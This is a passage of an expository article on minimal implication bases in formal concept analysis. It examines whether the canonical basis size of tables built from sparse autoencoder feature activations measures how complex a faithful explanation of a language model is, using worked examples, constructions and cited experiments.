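# Minimal implication bases as a measure of how large a faithful model explanation must be

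## Implications, bases and what a complete explanation would list

An implication basis is a list of if-then rules that summarises a table of which objects have which properties. A rule holds in the table when every object with one set of properties also has another, and a list of such rules is a basis when every rule that holds follows from those on the list. Much of the theory dates from the 1980s. Wild (2014), in *The joy of implications, aka pure Horn formulas*, traces it to five fields, among them database theory, lattice theory and formal concept analysis (the study of tables of objects and properties). Researchers in these fields often did not know of each other's results. One of those results is that every finite table has a uniquely defined basis, called the canonical or Duquenne–Guigues basis, and that no other basis for that table has fewer rules.

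People who study neural networks now produce tables of this kind. They break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which seem to stand for recognisable things such as London or cities in general, and record which inputs activate each one. This gives a question from lattice theory a new use. If an explanation of a model is a complete list of the rules relating its features, how short can it be? The canonical basis gives an exact answer for any given table, but it is less clear whether that answer measures the complexity of an explanation. A table with five features is enough to show some of the difficulties.

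### From activations to a table

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a vector of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the common version as

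$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of a is the activation of one feature, and there are usually more features than coordinates in x. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of a, which pushes most activations to zero on any given input. The mean number of features that remain active on one input has the name L0.

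A feature counts as active on an input when its activation is above zero. A feature table has a row for each input, a column for each feature, and a mark wherever a feature is active. In formal concept analysis, this table is called a formal context. Zhang and colleagues explicitly build such a table and apply the field's standard methods to it.

The step discards useful information about how strongly each feature fires. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that knowing exactly when an SAE feature fires is not enough to understand it, unless one can also explain the strength of the activation or argue that the strength does not matter. The paper tests whether strength matters in its own models by inserting a step function at every node and measuring how well the models still do their tasks. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin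 and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs whose activations could only be zero or one. The features became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse. Binary training also produced more features that fire very often and have no recognisable meaning, and ordinary SAEs scored slightly higher on interpretability once the scores took frequency into account.

The rules also depend on the cut-off for counting a feature as active, and a cut-off of zero includes even faint activations. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". It is also active whenever another feature in the same SAE fires on political words such as "Republican", so the table yields a rule from politics to time with no exceptions. But the time feature is only faintly active on those political words, and a slightly higher cut-off would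 remove the rule.

### Five features and five inputs

Suppose a model has five features: L (London), P (Paris), C (city), U (UK) and F (France). They form the vocabulary, the set of features that rules may use. Five inputs activate them as follows.

| Input | L | P | C | U | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about London | × | | × | × | |
| A sentence about Paris | | × | × | | × |
| A sentence about an unnamed city | | | × | | |
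| A sentence about the UK | | | | × | |
| A sentence about France | | | | | × |

The closure of a set of features contains every feature that is active on all the inputs where the whole set is active. Only the London sentence activates L, and it also activates C and U, so the closure of L is LCU (a string of letters stands for a set). The closure of CU is also LCU, since the London sentence is the only input that activates both C and U. C is active on three inputs that share no other feature, so the closure of C is just C. No input activates both U and F, so every feature is trivially active on all such inputs, and the closure of UF is the whole vocabulary, LPCUF.

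A set is closed if it equals its own closure. The closed sets of any table are the intersections of its rows, together with the full vocabulary. This table has seven: the empty set, C, U, F, LCU, PCF and LPCUF. Each is paired with the inputs on which all its features are active, and the seven pairs, ordered by inclusion, form the table's concept lattice.

An implication A → B holds when every input that activates all of A also activates all of B, or equivalently, when the closure of A contains B. Even this small table has 663 valid implications. In 243 of them, the conclusion only repeats part of the premise. Another 384, such as LP → F, are vacuous: no input in the table activates the whole premise, so there can be no counterexample. Only the remaining 36 give information about inputs in the table.

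Most of the 663 rules follow from others. For example, given L and F, the rule L → CU adds C and U, and then CF → P adds P, so LF → P need not be listed. Applying rules until nothing new appears is called forward chaining. Arias and Balcázar (2011), in *Construction and learnability of canonical Horn formulas*, recall the standard result that forward chaining derives exactly the implications that follow from a list of rules, regardless of the order in which they are applied.

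A list of rules is sound when every rule on it holds in the table. It is complete when every implication that holds in the table follows from the list. The two properties are independent. The single rule L → CU is sound but far from complete. Listing ∅ → L, ∅ → P and so on for every feature would be unsound but complete, because every implication follows from those rules.

The canonical basis is a sound and complete list that uses a particular kind of premise, the pseudo-intent. Kuznetsov (2019), in *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis Part 1*, gives the usual definition, which refers to itself but does so harmlessly, since it only ever looks at smaller sets. A pseudo-intent is a set that is not closed and that contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-intent inside it. One finds them by working upwards from the empty set:

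- The empty set is closed, so it does not qualify.
- Among single features, C, U and F are closed. L and P are not closed and have no smaller pseudo-intents inside them, so both qualify.
- A pair with L in it would have to contain LCU, which no pair can, and the same goes for P and PCF. That leaves CU, CF and UF. None of them is closed, and all their single features are, so all three qualify.
- Nothing larger qualifies. CUF, for instance, contains the pseudo-intent CU without containing its closure LCU.

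Each pseudo-intent supplies one rule, with its closure as the conclusion. Leaving out features that the premise already mentions, the canonical basis is

1. L → CU
2. P → CF
3. CU → L
4. CF → P
5. UF → LPC

All 663 implications follow from these five. Under the last rule, a sentence that mentions both the UK and France activates London, Paris and city. This holds vacuously, because the table contains no such sentence. The list would still be incomplete without the rule, because none of the other four applies to U and F alone, so UF would wrongly count as a closed set. The rule records that U and F never occur together. An implication can't express this directly because its conclusion can only switch features on, so the nearest equivalent is a premise that implies every feature.

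Now add a sixth input, a sentence about Manchester, which activates C and U only. It refutes CU → L. The set CU is now a row of the table and therefore closed, so it stops being a pseudo-intent, and no new pseudo-intent takes its place. The basis shrinks to four rules:

1. L → CU
2. P → CF
3. CF → P
4. UF → LPC

Meanwhile, the number of closed sets rises from seven to eight. The model has shown more varied behaviour, yet the complete list of rules about it has become shorter, because each rule excludes something and a model that does more things leaves fewer to exclude. This is a problem for using the length of the list to measure how much the model does.

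### Why no complete list has fewer rules

Guigues and Duquenne (1986), in *Familles minimales d'implications informatives résultant d'un tableau de données binaires*, introduced the basis to formal concept analysis. Arias and Balcázar credit David Maier with describing it earlier, apart from minor differences, in his 1980 work on databases. The basis's minimality can be checked directly in the five-input table. A complete list must contain some rule that fires on UF, or else UF would count as closed. U and F are each closed, so no rule with a smaller premise can fire on UF and add anything, and the premise must be exactly UF. The same reasoning requires rules with the premises L, P, CU and CF, so every complete list has at least five rules.

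In larger tables the premises are not always forced like this, and the proof takes a little more work. It first shows that the canonical basis is complete. Suppose that a set X obeys every rule in the basis but is not closed. X then contains the closure of each pseudo-intent strictly inside it, because it obeys the corresponding rule. This makes X itself a pseudo-intent, so the basis contains a rule with X as its premise and the closure of X as its conclusion. X breaks that rule, which is a contradiction. The sets that obey the basis are therefore exactly the closed ones, as completeness requires.

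For any pseudo-intent Q, a sound and complete list must contain a rule A → B with A inside Q and some of B outside Q, because Q is not closed. The claim is that no single rule can do this for two different pseudo-intents, Q and R.

- If Q lies inside R, then the closure of Q lies inside R as well, by the definition of a pseudo-intent. B is part of the closure of A, hence of the closure of Q, so all of B is inside R.
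- If neither contains the other, consider their overlap. Any pseudo-intent inside the overlap is strictly smaller than both Q and R, so both of them contain its closure, and so does the overlap. The overlap thus obeys the whole canonical basis and is closed. A lies in it, so B does too, and none of B is outside Q or R.

Every pseudo-intent therefore needs a rule of its own, and the canonical basis has one rule per pseudo-intent and no others.

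Arias and Balcázar reach the same conclusion by a different route, which has the advantage of being a usable procedure. Start from any basis. Replace each conclusion with the full closure of its premise. Then enlarge each premise by forward chaining, using only the rules whose premises have a different closure from its own. Finally delete the duplicates, the rules whose premise has swollen to equal its conclusion, and any rule that another one with a smaller premise and the same conclusion makes unnecessary. No step adds a rule, and the procedure always ends at the canonical basis, so even a basis of the smallest possible size cannot be smaller than that. For the original five-input table one could start from a clumsy list of eight:

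L → C, L → U, P → C, P → F, CU → L, CF → P, UF → C, LF → P.

The two rules for L merge, and so do the two for P. The premise LF grows to the entire vocabulary, so its rule drops out, which leaves five rules.

### Three notions of size

The size of a basis can be measured by its number of rules or by its total length, which is the number of times it mentions a feature. The textbook form of the canonical basis repeats each premise inside its conclusion, which makes it 25 mentions long for the five-input table. Leaving out the repetitions, as above, reduces this to 17. UF → LPC can also be shortened to UF → C, because C and U together give L, and C and F together give P. This brings the length down to 15, which is the minimum. All three versions have five rules, so a list can have the fewest rules possible and still be much longer than it needs to be. However, Wild's survey includes a theorem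 that a basis of least total length always has the fewest rules.

The choice of measure affects how hard the shortest list is to find. Given a basis, the procedure of Arias and Balcázar finds one with the fewest rules in quadratic time, though starting from the table itself is harder. If every rule may have only one feature in its conclusion, as is common in logic, the shortest list for the five-input table has seven rules instead of five. Finding the shortest list of that sort is NP-hard in general, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, and Wild notes that even getting close to the minimum is hard. The list with the smallest total length also has the fewest one-conclusion rules, so it is no easier to find. The canonical basis is convenient partly because each rule counts once, however many features it has in its conclusion.

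A third quantity, the number of closed sets, counts the combinations of features that the rules allow, which is the size of the concept lattice. The size of the basis is the number of constraints in a minimal set governing those combinations. The table below continues the example past Manchester, and each row includes the inputs from the rows above it.

| Inputs | Fewest rules | Least total length | Closed sets |
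|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| and Manchester (C, U) | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| and Lyon (C, F) | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| and the Channel Tunnel (U, F) | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| and twin towns in both countries (C, U, F) | 4 | 12 | 11 |

Each new kind of input adds a closed set, but the number of rules falls, levels off and then rises. The rise comes with the twin-towns sentence. Before it is added, one rule with the premise CUF covers every combination that never occurs in the table. CUF does occur in the twin-towns sentence, which refutes that rule, so the basis needs two narrower rules instead, one for London in a French context and one for Paris in a British one.

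If the five features were independent and all 32 combinations occurred, the basis would be empty and there would be 32 closed sets. If all five were active on every input, there would be one rule, ∅ → LPCUF, and one closed set. The rule counts differ by only one, even though the first model produces every possible combination of features and the second produces only one. Kuznetsov showed with a simple example in *On the Intractability of Computing the Duquenne-Guigues Base* that the basis can also be exponentially larger than the table it summarises.

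Every implication that holds in a table follows from a complete list, but the list can still miss facts that are not implications. In the original table, every input activates at least one of C, U and F. No list of implications can express this, because implications cannot express "or". The empty set obeys all five rules, though no input leaves every feature inactive. A complete list determines the closed sets exactly, but it determines the rows only up to intersections. For example, removing the unnamed-city sentence from the original table would not change any rule, because its row is the intersection of the London and Paris rows.

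### Support and confidence

For the same reason the basis is blind to frequency. A thousand copies of the London sentence would leave it unchanged. Two standard measures put the frequencies back. The support of a rule is the share of inputs on which all its features are active, premise and conclusion together. Its confidence is the share of the inputs activating the premise that also activate the conclusion. In the six-input table, the one with Manchester, some values are:

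| Rule | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| L → CU | 1/6 | 1/1 |
| CU → L | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| C → U | 2/6 | 2/4 |
| UF → LPC | 0/6 | 0/0, which counts as 1 |

An implication is a rule with confidence 1, and a vacuous implication has that confidence only by convention. Any support threshold above zero removes vacuous implications. Wild describes the use of such thresholds in shopping-basket analysis, where one might require the premise to occur in 70 per cent of transactions. That requirement would remove every implication from the London table. Such thresholds discard rare but real regularities along with the vacuous ones.

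Lowering the required confidence addresses a different problem, that of rules with a few exceptions. If a table held 99 London sentences and one about Manchester, CU → L would have a confidence of 99 per cent, but the canonical basis would still omit it. Luxenburger's *Implications partielles dans un contexte* (1991) developed a theory of such "implications with a few exceptions", with their own bases.

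We should expect exceptions in tables that come from SAEs, mostly for reasons unrelated to the language model. The sparsity penalty increases with each active feature. If London always implies city, the SAE can activate one fewer feature by encoding the city information in the London feature and leaving the city feature inactive. This is usually called feature absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia, where the SAE learns one feature for India and another for "Asia except India". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption lowers the training loss whenever the specific feature occurs only together with the general one, as labrador does with dog, and these are the same cases in which one would expect an implication.

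Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, require that in a good feature hierarchy, a parent feature should be active whenever its more specific child is. They score this by the confidence of the rule from child to parent. In SAEs trained on visual data, they found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies, sometimes by turning the parent off and sometimes by gradually weakening it.

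Suppose absorption silences C on the London sentence in the original table, so that only L and U are active there. L → CU becomes L → U, and the basis loses the rule that London is a city. City and UK now never occur together, so CU → L is replaced by CU → LPF, a spurious rule that holds only vacuously. Despite these changes, the basis still has five rules and the table still has seven closed sets.

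### Faithful to the table, faithful to the model

A list of rules is faithful to the table when it is sound and complete, as the canonical basis always is. It is causally faithful when it describes what the model computes. Testing this requires intervening on the model by switching a feature off or on and seeing what changes downstream.

The first kind of faithfulness does not guarantee the second. In the SAE formula above, each activation depends on x alone, so no feature switches on another feature of the same SAE. The rule L → CU means that the city and UK features fire on every vector on which the London feature fires. Top-K SAEs keep only the k strongest activations on each input, so one feature can push another out, but that competition happens in the SAE, not in the language model. The limit of k also creates many vacuous rules, because k + 1 features never fire together and so any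 k + 1 features imply everything.

The rule from political words to time words that Cao and colleagues found is also sound, and it would belong in a complete account of the table. They propose screening out such pairs with a second condition, which compares the directions that the two features write into x with a direction that a separate classifier finds for the narrower concept. This is a sensible filter for shared meaning, but it involves no intervention, so it too leaves the causal question open.

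Rules between features at different layers could describe a mechanism, but the table isn't enough to determine which one. Suppose one model stores the fact that London is in the UK and activates U in a later layer because L was active in an earlier one, while a second model activates U only when the text itself mentions Britain. If every London sentence in the sample happens to mention Britain, the two models produce the same table, and so the same closed sets and canonical basis. Suppressing L would distinguish them, because U would disappear only in the first model.

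## A table of 60 inputs whose shortest rule list has a million entries

In the London example, the basis never had more rules than the table had inputs. For a long time, researchers in formal concept analysis did not know whether a basis could be exponentially larger than its table. Kuznetsov showed in 2004 that it can, using a family of tables in which adding three inputs and two features doubles the number of rules. A 1992 database result by Mannila and Räihä already implied that such tables exist. But translating it into features that are either active or inactive gave tables with at least 49 inputs and no clear general pattern, whereas one can check Kuznetsov's tables by hand.

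### One feature from each pair

The vocabulary consists of a feature $m_0$ and n pairs of features, with $m_i$ and $m_{n+i}$ forming pair i. Each pair contributes three inputs:

- one on which $m_0$ and both features of the pair are inactive,
- one on which only $m_i$ is inactive,
- one on which only $m_{n+i}$ is inactive.

All the other features are active, so there are 3n inputs and 2n + 1 features. For n = 2 the pairs are $m_1, m_3$ and $m_2, m_4$, and the table looks like this:

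| Input | $m_0$ | $m_1$ | $m_3$ | $m_2$ | $m_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 off | | | | × | × |
| Pair 2 off | | × | × | | |
| $m_1$ off | × | | × | × | × |
| $m_3$ off | × | × | | × | × |
| $m_2$ off | × | × | × | | × |
| $m_4$ off | × | × | × | × | |

Finding the basis starts with the closure of an arbitrary set X. If X leaves out a paired feature, some input has only that feature inactive. All of X is active on that input, so the closure of X leaves the feature out too. The closure can therefore add only $m_0$, and it does so when X is never fully active on an input where $m_0$ is inactive. Each of those inputs has a whole pair inactive, so this happens exactly when X contains at least one feature from every pair.

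Let P contain exactly one feature from each pair, and nothing else. P is not closed, because its closure adds $m_0$. Removing any feature from P leaves some pair unrepresented, so every smaller set inside P is closed, which makes P a pseudo-intent. There are $2^n$ ways to choose P. Kuznetsov's proof ends there, but no other set is a pseudo-intent, because any other set that is not closed contains some P but not $m_0$, and so does not contain the closure of P.

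For n = 2 the basis has four rules: $m_1m_2 → m_0$, $m_1m_4 → m_0$, $m_3m_2 → m_0$ and $m_3m_4 → m_0$. For n = 20 the table has 60 inputs and 41 features, or 2,460 cells, and the basis has 1,048,576 rules. None of them can be merged or dropped, because for each premise P in the basis, only a rule whose premise is exactly P can fire on P and add a feature. The London table needed a rule with the premise UF for the same reason. Each rule mentions 21 features, so the shortest complete list has about 22 million feature mentions.

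None of these rules is vacuous, because P and $m_0$ are active together on every input where the only inactive feature is a paired feature outside P. There are n such inputs, so each of the million rules has a support of one third and a confidence of 1. Only a very strict support threshold would remove them.

Marks fill 96 per cent of the table's cells, but adding inactive features can make it as sparse as the output of an SAE. Suppose the dictionary also contains 3,031 features that are inactive on all 60 inputs. It then has 3,072 features, the smallest size used for the SAEs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). About 39 features are active on an average input, which is normal for an SAE, and almost 99 per cent of the table is empty. The argument about P still holds, so the million rules remain. The table is still unusual because the same 41 features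 are nearly always active together. It is a worst case, and *Average Size of Implicational Bases* (Kahn and Bazin, 2018) shows that random tables have much smaller bases on average.

A similar construction uses groups of three features instead of pairs. Its table has 4n inputs and $3^n$ rules, so 60 inputs give 14,348,907 rules. Kuznetsov also gives a version for any graph, in which each vertex is a feature and each edge is an input with the features at its two ends off. The premises are then the minimal sets of vertices that touch every edge. The table above is the special case where the graph is n edges that share no vertices.

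### Twenty more features and only 42 rules

All million rules follow from the fact that $m_0$ is active whenever every pair has at least one active feature. For n = 20, a circuit with 21 gates computes $m_0$ correctly on all 60 inputs, using one OR gate for each pair and one AND gate to combine the results. The circuit also shows that $m_0$ is never active when both features in a pair are off. The million rules don't include this, because no implication in the original vocabulary can express it without an "or" in its conclusion.

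The rule list becomes short too if the vocabulary includes the outputs of the OR gates. Add a feature $o_i$ for each pair, active whenever $m_i$ or $m_{n+i}$ is. The following rules hold in the enlarged table:

- $m_i → o_i$ and $m_{n+i} → o_i$ for every pair, which makes 2n rules,
- $o_1 \dots o_n → m_0$,
- $m_0 → o_1 \dots o_n$.

To show that these 2n + 2 rules are complete, take any set X that obeys them and check that it is closed. For each paired feature missing from X, select the input on which only that feature is off. For each $o_i$ missing from X, select the input on which the whole of pair i is off. If X lacks $o_i$, it must also lack $m_0$, $m_i$ and $m_{n+i}$, so everything in X is active on the selected inputs. If X lacks $m_0$, it must lack some $o_i$, so at least one selected input has $m_0$ off. The features active on all the selected inputs are therefore exactly those in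 X, and X is closed. (If nothing is missing, X is the whole vocabulary, which is closed anyway.)

The list is also the canonical basis, at least for n ≥ 2. None of its premises is closed, but every proper subset of a premise is, so each premise is a pseudo-intent. Any other pseudo-intent would have to satisfy all 2n + 2 rules, which would make it closed, so there are no others. For n = 20, the basis has 42 rules.

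This compression is well known in logic. *On Approximate Horn Formula Minimization*, by Bhattacharya, DasGupta and colleagues, starts from the same $2^n$ rules, without the table, and reduces them to $2n + 1$ by adding $n$ new variables. Turán's *On the minimization of Horn formulas* (2012) lists the example under a 1993 paper by Flögel, Kleine Büning and Lettmann. The list of $2n + 1$ rules lacks the rule $m_0 → o_1 \dots o_n$ because it only has to reproduce what follows for the original features. A complete list for the enlarged table also has to cover the new features, so it needs the extra rule.

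Adding features reduces the number of rules only when n is at least 4. For n = 2 it increases the number from four to six, and for n = 3 there are eight rules either way. New features can also reduce the total length without reducing the number of rules. In another example from Bhattacharya and colleagues, each of n features implies each of n others. With n = 20, this takes 20 rules and 420 mentions of features. If all the rules go through one new feature instead, there are 21 rules but only 61 mentions.

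The same 60 inputs give very different counts depending on which features the vocabulary contains:

| Vocabulary | Features | Fewest rules | Closed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m_0$ and the $o_i$ | 21 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| $m_0$ and the pairs | 41 | 1,048,576 | about 2.2 × 10¹² |
| All of them | 61 | 42 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ |

This matters for SAEs because whoever trains one chooses the size of its dictionary. Huang and colleagues describe larger dictionaries as attractive because they can separate things that smaller ones merge. Suppose a small SAE learns the 20 features $o_i$, and a larger one replaces each of them with two more specific features. The shortest complete list then grows from two rules to more than a million, although the language model and the inputs are the same. The list grows because the larger dictionary lacks some convenient general features, so its length doesn't show that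 the model's behaviour is complicated.

*Common equivalence and size after forgetting* (Liberatore, 2020) studies the reverse operation, removing variables from a set of rules while keeping all the consequences for the remaining variables. The result contains less information, but Liberatore proves that it sometimes has to be exponentially larger than the original, even when all the rules are implications. Deleting the $o_i$ from the enlarged table is an example.

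He also asks what it means when a new variable makes a set of rules much shorter. The variable may only save space, or it may stand for something real that nobody had observed directly. We can at least investigate this for a neural network. If the model computes $m_0$ by first checking each pair, it should have internal states corresponding to the $o_i$, and changing those states should change $m_0$. If it has no such states, the 42 rules are still true of the table, but they don't describe how the model works.

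New features can shorten a list, but they also make lists harder to compare. Comparing two lists of implications in the same vocabulary is easy, because forward chaining quickly checks whether each rule on one list follows from the other. When the lists contain extra features and only the consequences for the original ones matter, Flögel and colleagues proved that the comparison is co-NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose a restriction that makes it fast again. A new feature may appear only as the conclusion of a rule or as the sole premise of a rule that concludes an original feature. But under this restriction, eliminating the new features increases the size at most quadratically, so they never shorten a list exponentially. The $o_i$ violate the restriction because they all appear together in one premise.

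### Three active features out of ten

A much simpler regularity can also produce a long list. Suppose a table has ten features, every input activates exactly three, and each of the 120 possible triples occurs. Any set of up to three features is closed, because the triples containing it share no other feature. No input activates four features, so the closure of any set of four is the whole vocabulary, and each set of four is a pseudo-intent. Sets of five to nine features are not pseudo-intents, because they contain sets of four but not their closures. The whole vocabulary is not one either, because it is closed. The canonical basis therefore has one rule for each set of four, or 210 in total, although the sentence "exactly three features are active" describes the table completely.

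Kuznetsov mentions a similar case, in which the inputs are all the sets containing half of the features. The numbers of rules and inputs both grow exponentially with the number of features, so this case doesn't answer his question about bases that are large relative to their tables. If the inputs are instead all the sets of three features out of ten, there are 210 rules, or 1.75 per input, compared with more than 17,000 per input in the table with 60 inputs. Another difference is that all 210 rules are vacuous.

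The 210 rules also contain less information than the sentence, because any implication that holds for all inputs with exactly three active features also holds for those with fewer. Adding inputs with fewer than three active features to the table would leave the basis unchanged, since each such row is already an intersection of triples.

This is close to what happens in a Top-K SAE. As Huang and colleagues explain, an input has at most k active features, because the SAE selects the top k and then applies a ReLU, which sets any negative scores to zero. By the previous argument, the rules are the same as for exactly k. The smallest SAEs in their main experiment have 3,072 features and k = 32. If every combination of 32 features occurred, the basis would have about 10⁷⁸ rules, one for each set of 33. That would take more than 10⁷⁶ inputs, which is impossible in practice. A real table contains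 only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and its basis will depend heavily on which smaller combinations are missing.

Not all SAEs limit the number of active features per input. With BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, training keeps the kB highest activations across a batch of B inputs, so one input can have more than k active features if others have fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. This design doesn't force every set of k + 1 features to imply all the others, so switching to it can remove a large family of rules without any change to the language model.

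The value of k also affects rules that don't involve counting. Huang and colleagues paraphrased texts on which a feature was active and checked whether it stayed active. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, the average rate at which rare features stayed active fell from 64.5 per cent at k = 32 to 49.7 per cent at k = 128. They attribute the decline to crowding near the cut-off, where a small change in wording can reorder the features. A single paraphrase can therefore refute an implication by pushing the feature in its conclusion just below the cut-off.

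As with the pairs, extra features can shorten the list of 210. One method, due to Sinz, goes through the ten features in order and keeps a running count of the active ones. The new features record whether the count has reached one, two or three by a given point. *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver* (2018) describes a version that uses r(n − r) new features to limit n features to r active ones, or 21 in this case. Eighteen rules carry the count forward, and another 28 increase it when the next feature is active. Seven of those 28 apply when the count is already three, and their conclusion is the whole vocabulary. These 46 rules are enough to derive all 210.

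### Which explanations the bound applies to

The size of the canonical basis is a lower bound only for sound and complete lists of implications in a fixed vocabulary. The bound doesn't apply to explanations that leave out some implications, use additional features, or use other kinds of statement.

A small extension of the language, allowing "or" in the conclusions of rules, lets 41 rules replace the list of more than a million without adding new features. In Kuznetsov's table, whenever $m_0$ is inactive, the two features in each pair are either both active or both inactive. So two more rules hold for each pair: if $m_i$ is active, so is $m_{n+i}$ or $m_0$, and if $m_{n+i}$ is active, so is $m_i$ or $m_0$. For n = 20 this gives 40 rules. Together with the single implication $m_1 \dots m_{20} → m_0$, they are enough to derive the entire basis. To see this, take one active feature from each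 pair and suppose that $m_0$ is inactive. Each chosen feature then activates its partner, so all of $m_1$ to $m_{20}$ are active, and the single implication activates $m_0$, which contradicts the assumption. Forward chaining no longer works with these rules, because the derivation has to consider what would happen if $m_0$ were inactive.

The same extension doesn't help with three features out of ten. Call four of the features A, B, C and D. A complete list has to rule out the case in which only these four are active. The rule that does this can have only A, B, C and D in its premise, and none of them in its conclusion. If the premise omitted any of the four, the rule would also exclude some triple, and every triple occurs. Each set of four therefore needs its own rule, and the minimum is still 210. A shorter list requires either new features or a language that can express counts.

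It is sometimes possible to prove a lower bound that holds whatever new features one adds. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, do this for the constraint that at most one of n features is active. Without new features, this takes one rule for each pair, or 4,950 rules for n = 100. One can do better by arranging the 100 features in a square grid and adding a feature for each row and each column. Then 200 rules link the original features to their rows and columns, and 90 more prevent two rows or two columns from being active together, for a total of 290. Krapivin and colleagues prove that with at least eight features, every list needs at least

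$$2n + \sqrt{n+1} - 2$$

rules, regardless of which new features it uses and even if "or" is allowed in conclusions. For n = 100 this means at least 209. They needed a separate proof for this particular constraint, and the resulting bound grows in proportion to n, while the number of rules in the original vocabulary grows with its square.

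## Real tables compared with shuffled copies

Kuznetsov designed his tables to have enormous bases, and most tables are not like them. If basis size measures complexity, it should at least separate tables that people would call complicated from those they would call simple. Buzmakov, Dudyrev and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Experimental Study of Concise Representations of Concepts and Dependencies* by comparing real tables with shuffled copies. They treated the shuffled copies as the complicated ones because any rule that holds in a shuffled table is an accident, so nobody can interpret the table.

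### Four small tables

The four datasets were "Live in water", "Tea ladies", "Lattice of lattice properties" and "Bob Ross episodes". Buzmakov and colleagues shuffled each one 100 times by each of two methods. One method scatters the marks over the whole table and preserves only their total number. The other permutes the marks within each column, so every feature stays as frequent as before but loses any systematic relation to the others. They added the column shuffle because Borchmann and Hanika had found that, in random tables with a fixed density of marks, the numbers of closed sets and pseudo-intents were related in a way that did not look random.

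For each table they counted the closed sets, the pseudo-intents and other kinds of set, including minimal generators and proper premises. A set is a minimal generator if removing any feature changes its closure. A proper premise is a set that implies at least one feature outside itself that none of its smaller subsets implies. One rule per proper premise gives a complete list that is longer than the canonical basis but needs only a single pass of forward chaining.

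The Bob Ross table records what appears in the paintings of a television series. To keep the computation manageable, they used only its first 20 features, which gave these counts:

| Kind of set | Number |
|---|---|
| All subsets of the 20 features | 1,048,576 |
| Minimal generators | 259 |
| Proper premises | 192 |
| Closed sets | 112 |
| Pseudo-intents | 75 |

The canonical basis has 75 rules. In 33 of them, the premise is longer than necessary because a smaller set has the same closure.

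The shuffled copies had many more sets of each kind, and the sets were larger. "Tea ladies" and "Lattice of lattice properties" gave similar results. "Live in water" was the exception, because its counts fell within the range of its shuffled copies. Buzmakov and colleagues suggest that it either has no deep dependencies or is too small for shuffling to change much.

They also measured how often the union of two closed sets is itself closed. If it always is, every premise in the canonical basis has at most one feature, as in London → city. The real tables scored higher than their shuffled copies, again except for "Live in water". Scattering the marks changed the score more than shuffling columns did, so unequal feature frequencies probably explain part of the difference. The score also depends on the density of the table, so they do not propose a value that separates simple tables from complex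 ones.

In three of the four cases, the table with less structure had the longer list of rules. This agrees with one ordinary meaning of "complex", hard to interpret, but it is a problem if the list is supposed to be an explanation. The frequency of each feature, plus the fact that the features are independent, is enough to describe how a column-shuffled table arose. Most of a long rule list for such a table would describe accidents of the sample.

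### Every combination and no rules

If every combination of n features occurs, the basis is empty, as it would be for the five London features. The lattice then has its maximum size of $2^n$ closed sets and is called a Boolean lattice. Buzmakov and colleagues remark that it is complex for someone interpreting the lattice but very simple for someone reading the rules.

A table with n features needs only n inputs to produce a Boolean lattice. Suppose there are ten features and ten inputs, and each input has a different feature off and the rest on. Intersecting these rows gives every other combination, so the table has 1,024 closed sets and no rules. Deleting the input where only feature A is off leaves A on in all the remaining inputs, so the basis gains the rule ∅ → A and the number of closed sets falls to 512. According to *Rich subcontexts* (Albano, 2017), deleting one input can at most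 halve the number of closed sets.

Swapping the marks and the blanks gives a table in which each of the ten inputs activates exactly one feature. This table has 12 closed sets and 45 rules, one for each pair of features. It is hardly more complicated than the original, which has a large lattice and an empty basis.

The two sizes also diverge in larger real tables. Dürrschnabel, Koyda and Stumme (2021), in *Attribute Selection using Contranominal Scales*, give both for five datasets:

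| Dataset | Inputs | Features | Closed sets | Rules in canonical basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | 101 | 43 | 4,579 | 401 |
| Students | 1,000 | 32 | 17,603 | 2,826 |
| Wikipedia | 11,273 | 102 | 14,171 | 4,575 |
| Wiki44k | 45,021 | 101 | 21,923 | 7,040 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 119 | 238,710 | 2,323 |

Mushroom has about eleven times as many closed sets as Wiki44k but only a third as many rules, so which table is more complex depends on the measure.

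Bazin and Kahn (2025), in *Distances Between Formal Concept Analysis Structures*, asked whether tables with very different lattices also have very different rules. They defined one distance between lattices and another between sets of rules. Across 1,500 pairs of random tables with 50 inputs and ten features, the correlation between the two distances was only 0.14. It was 0.30 for small samples from the Bob Ross data and −0.10 for samples from Mushroom. The distances compare the contents of the lattices and rule sets, not their sizes. Bazin and Kahn also warn that the result for random tables may partly reflect how they generated the tables.

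### More inputs, more rules, then none

The features in a column-shuffled table are close to independent, so with enough inputs every combination would occur and the basis would be empty. The shuffled copies had large bases because the tables contained too few inputs for this to happen.

Suppose there are N inputs and each feature is active on a proportion p of them, independently of the others. Then k given features are all active together on $Np^k$ inputs on average. With 1,000 inputs and p = 0.1, a pair of features occurs together about ten times and a set of three about once. Most larger sets never occur.

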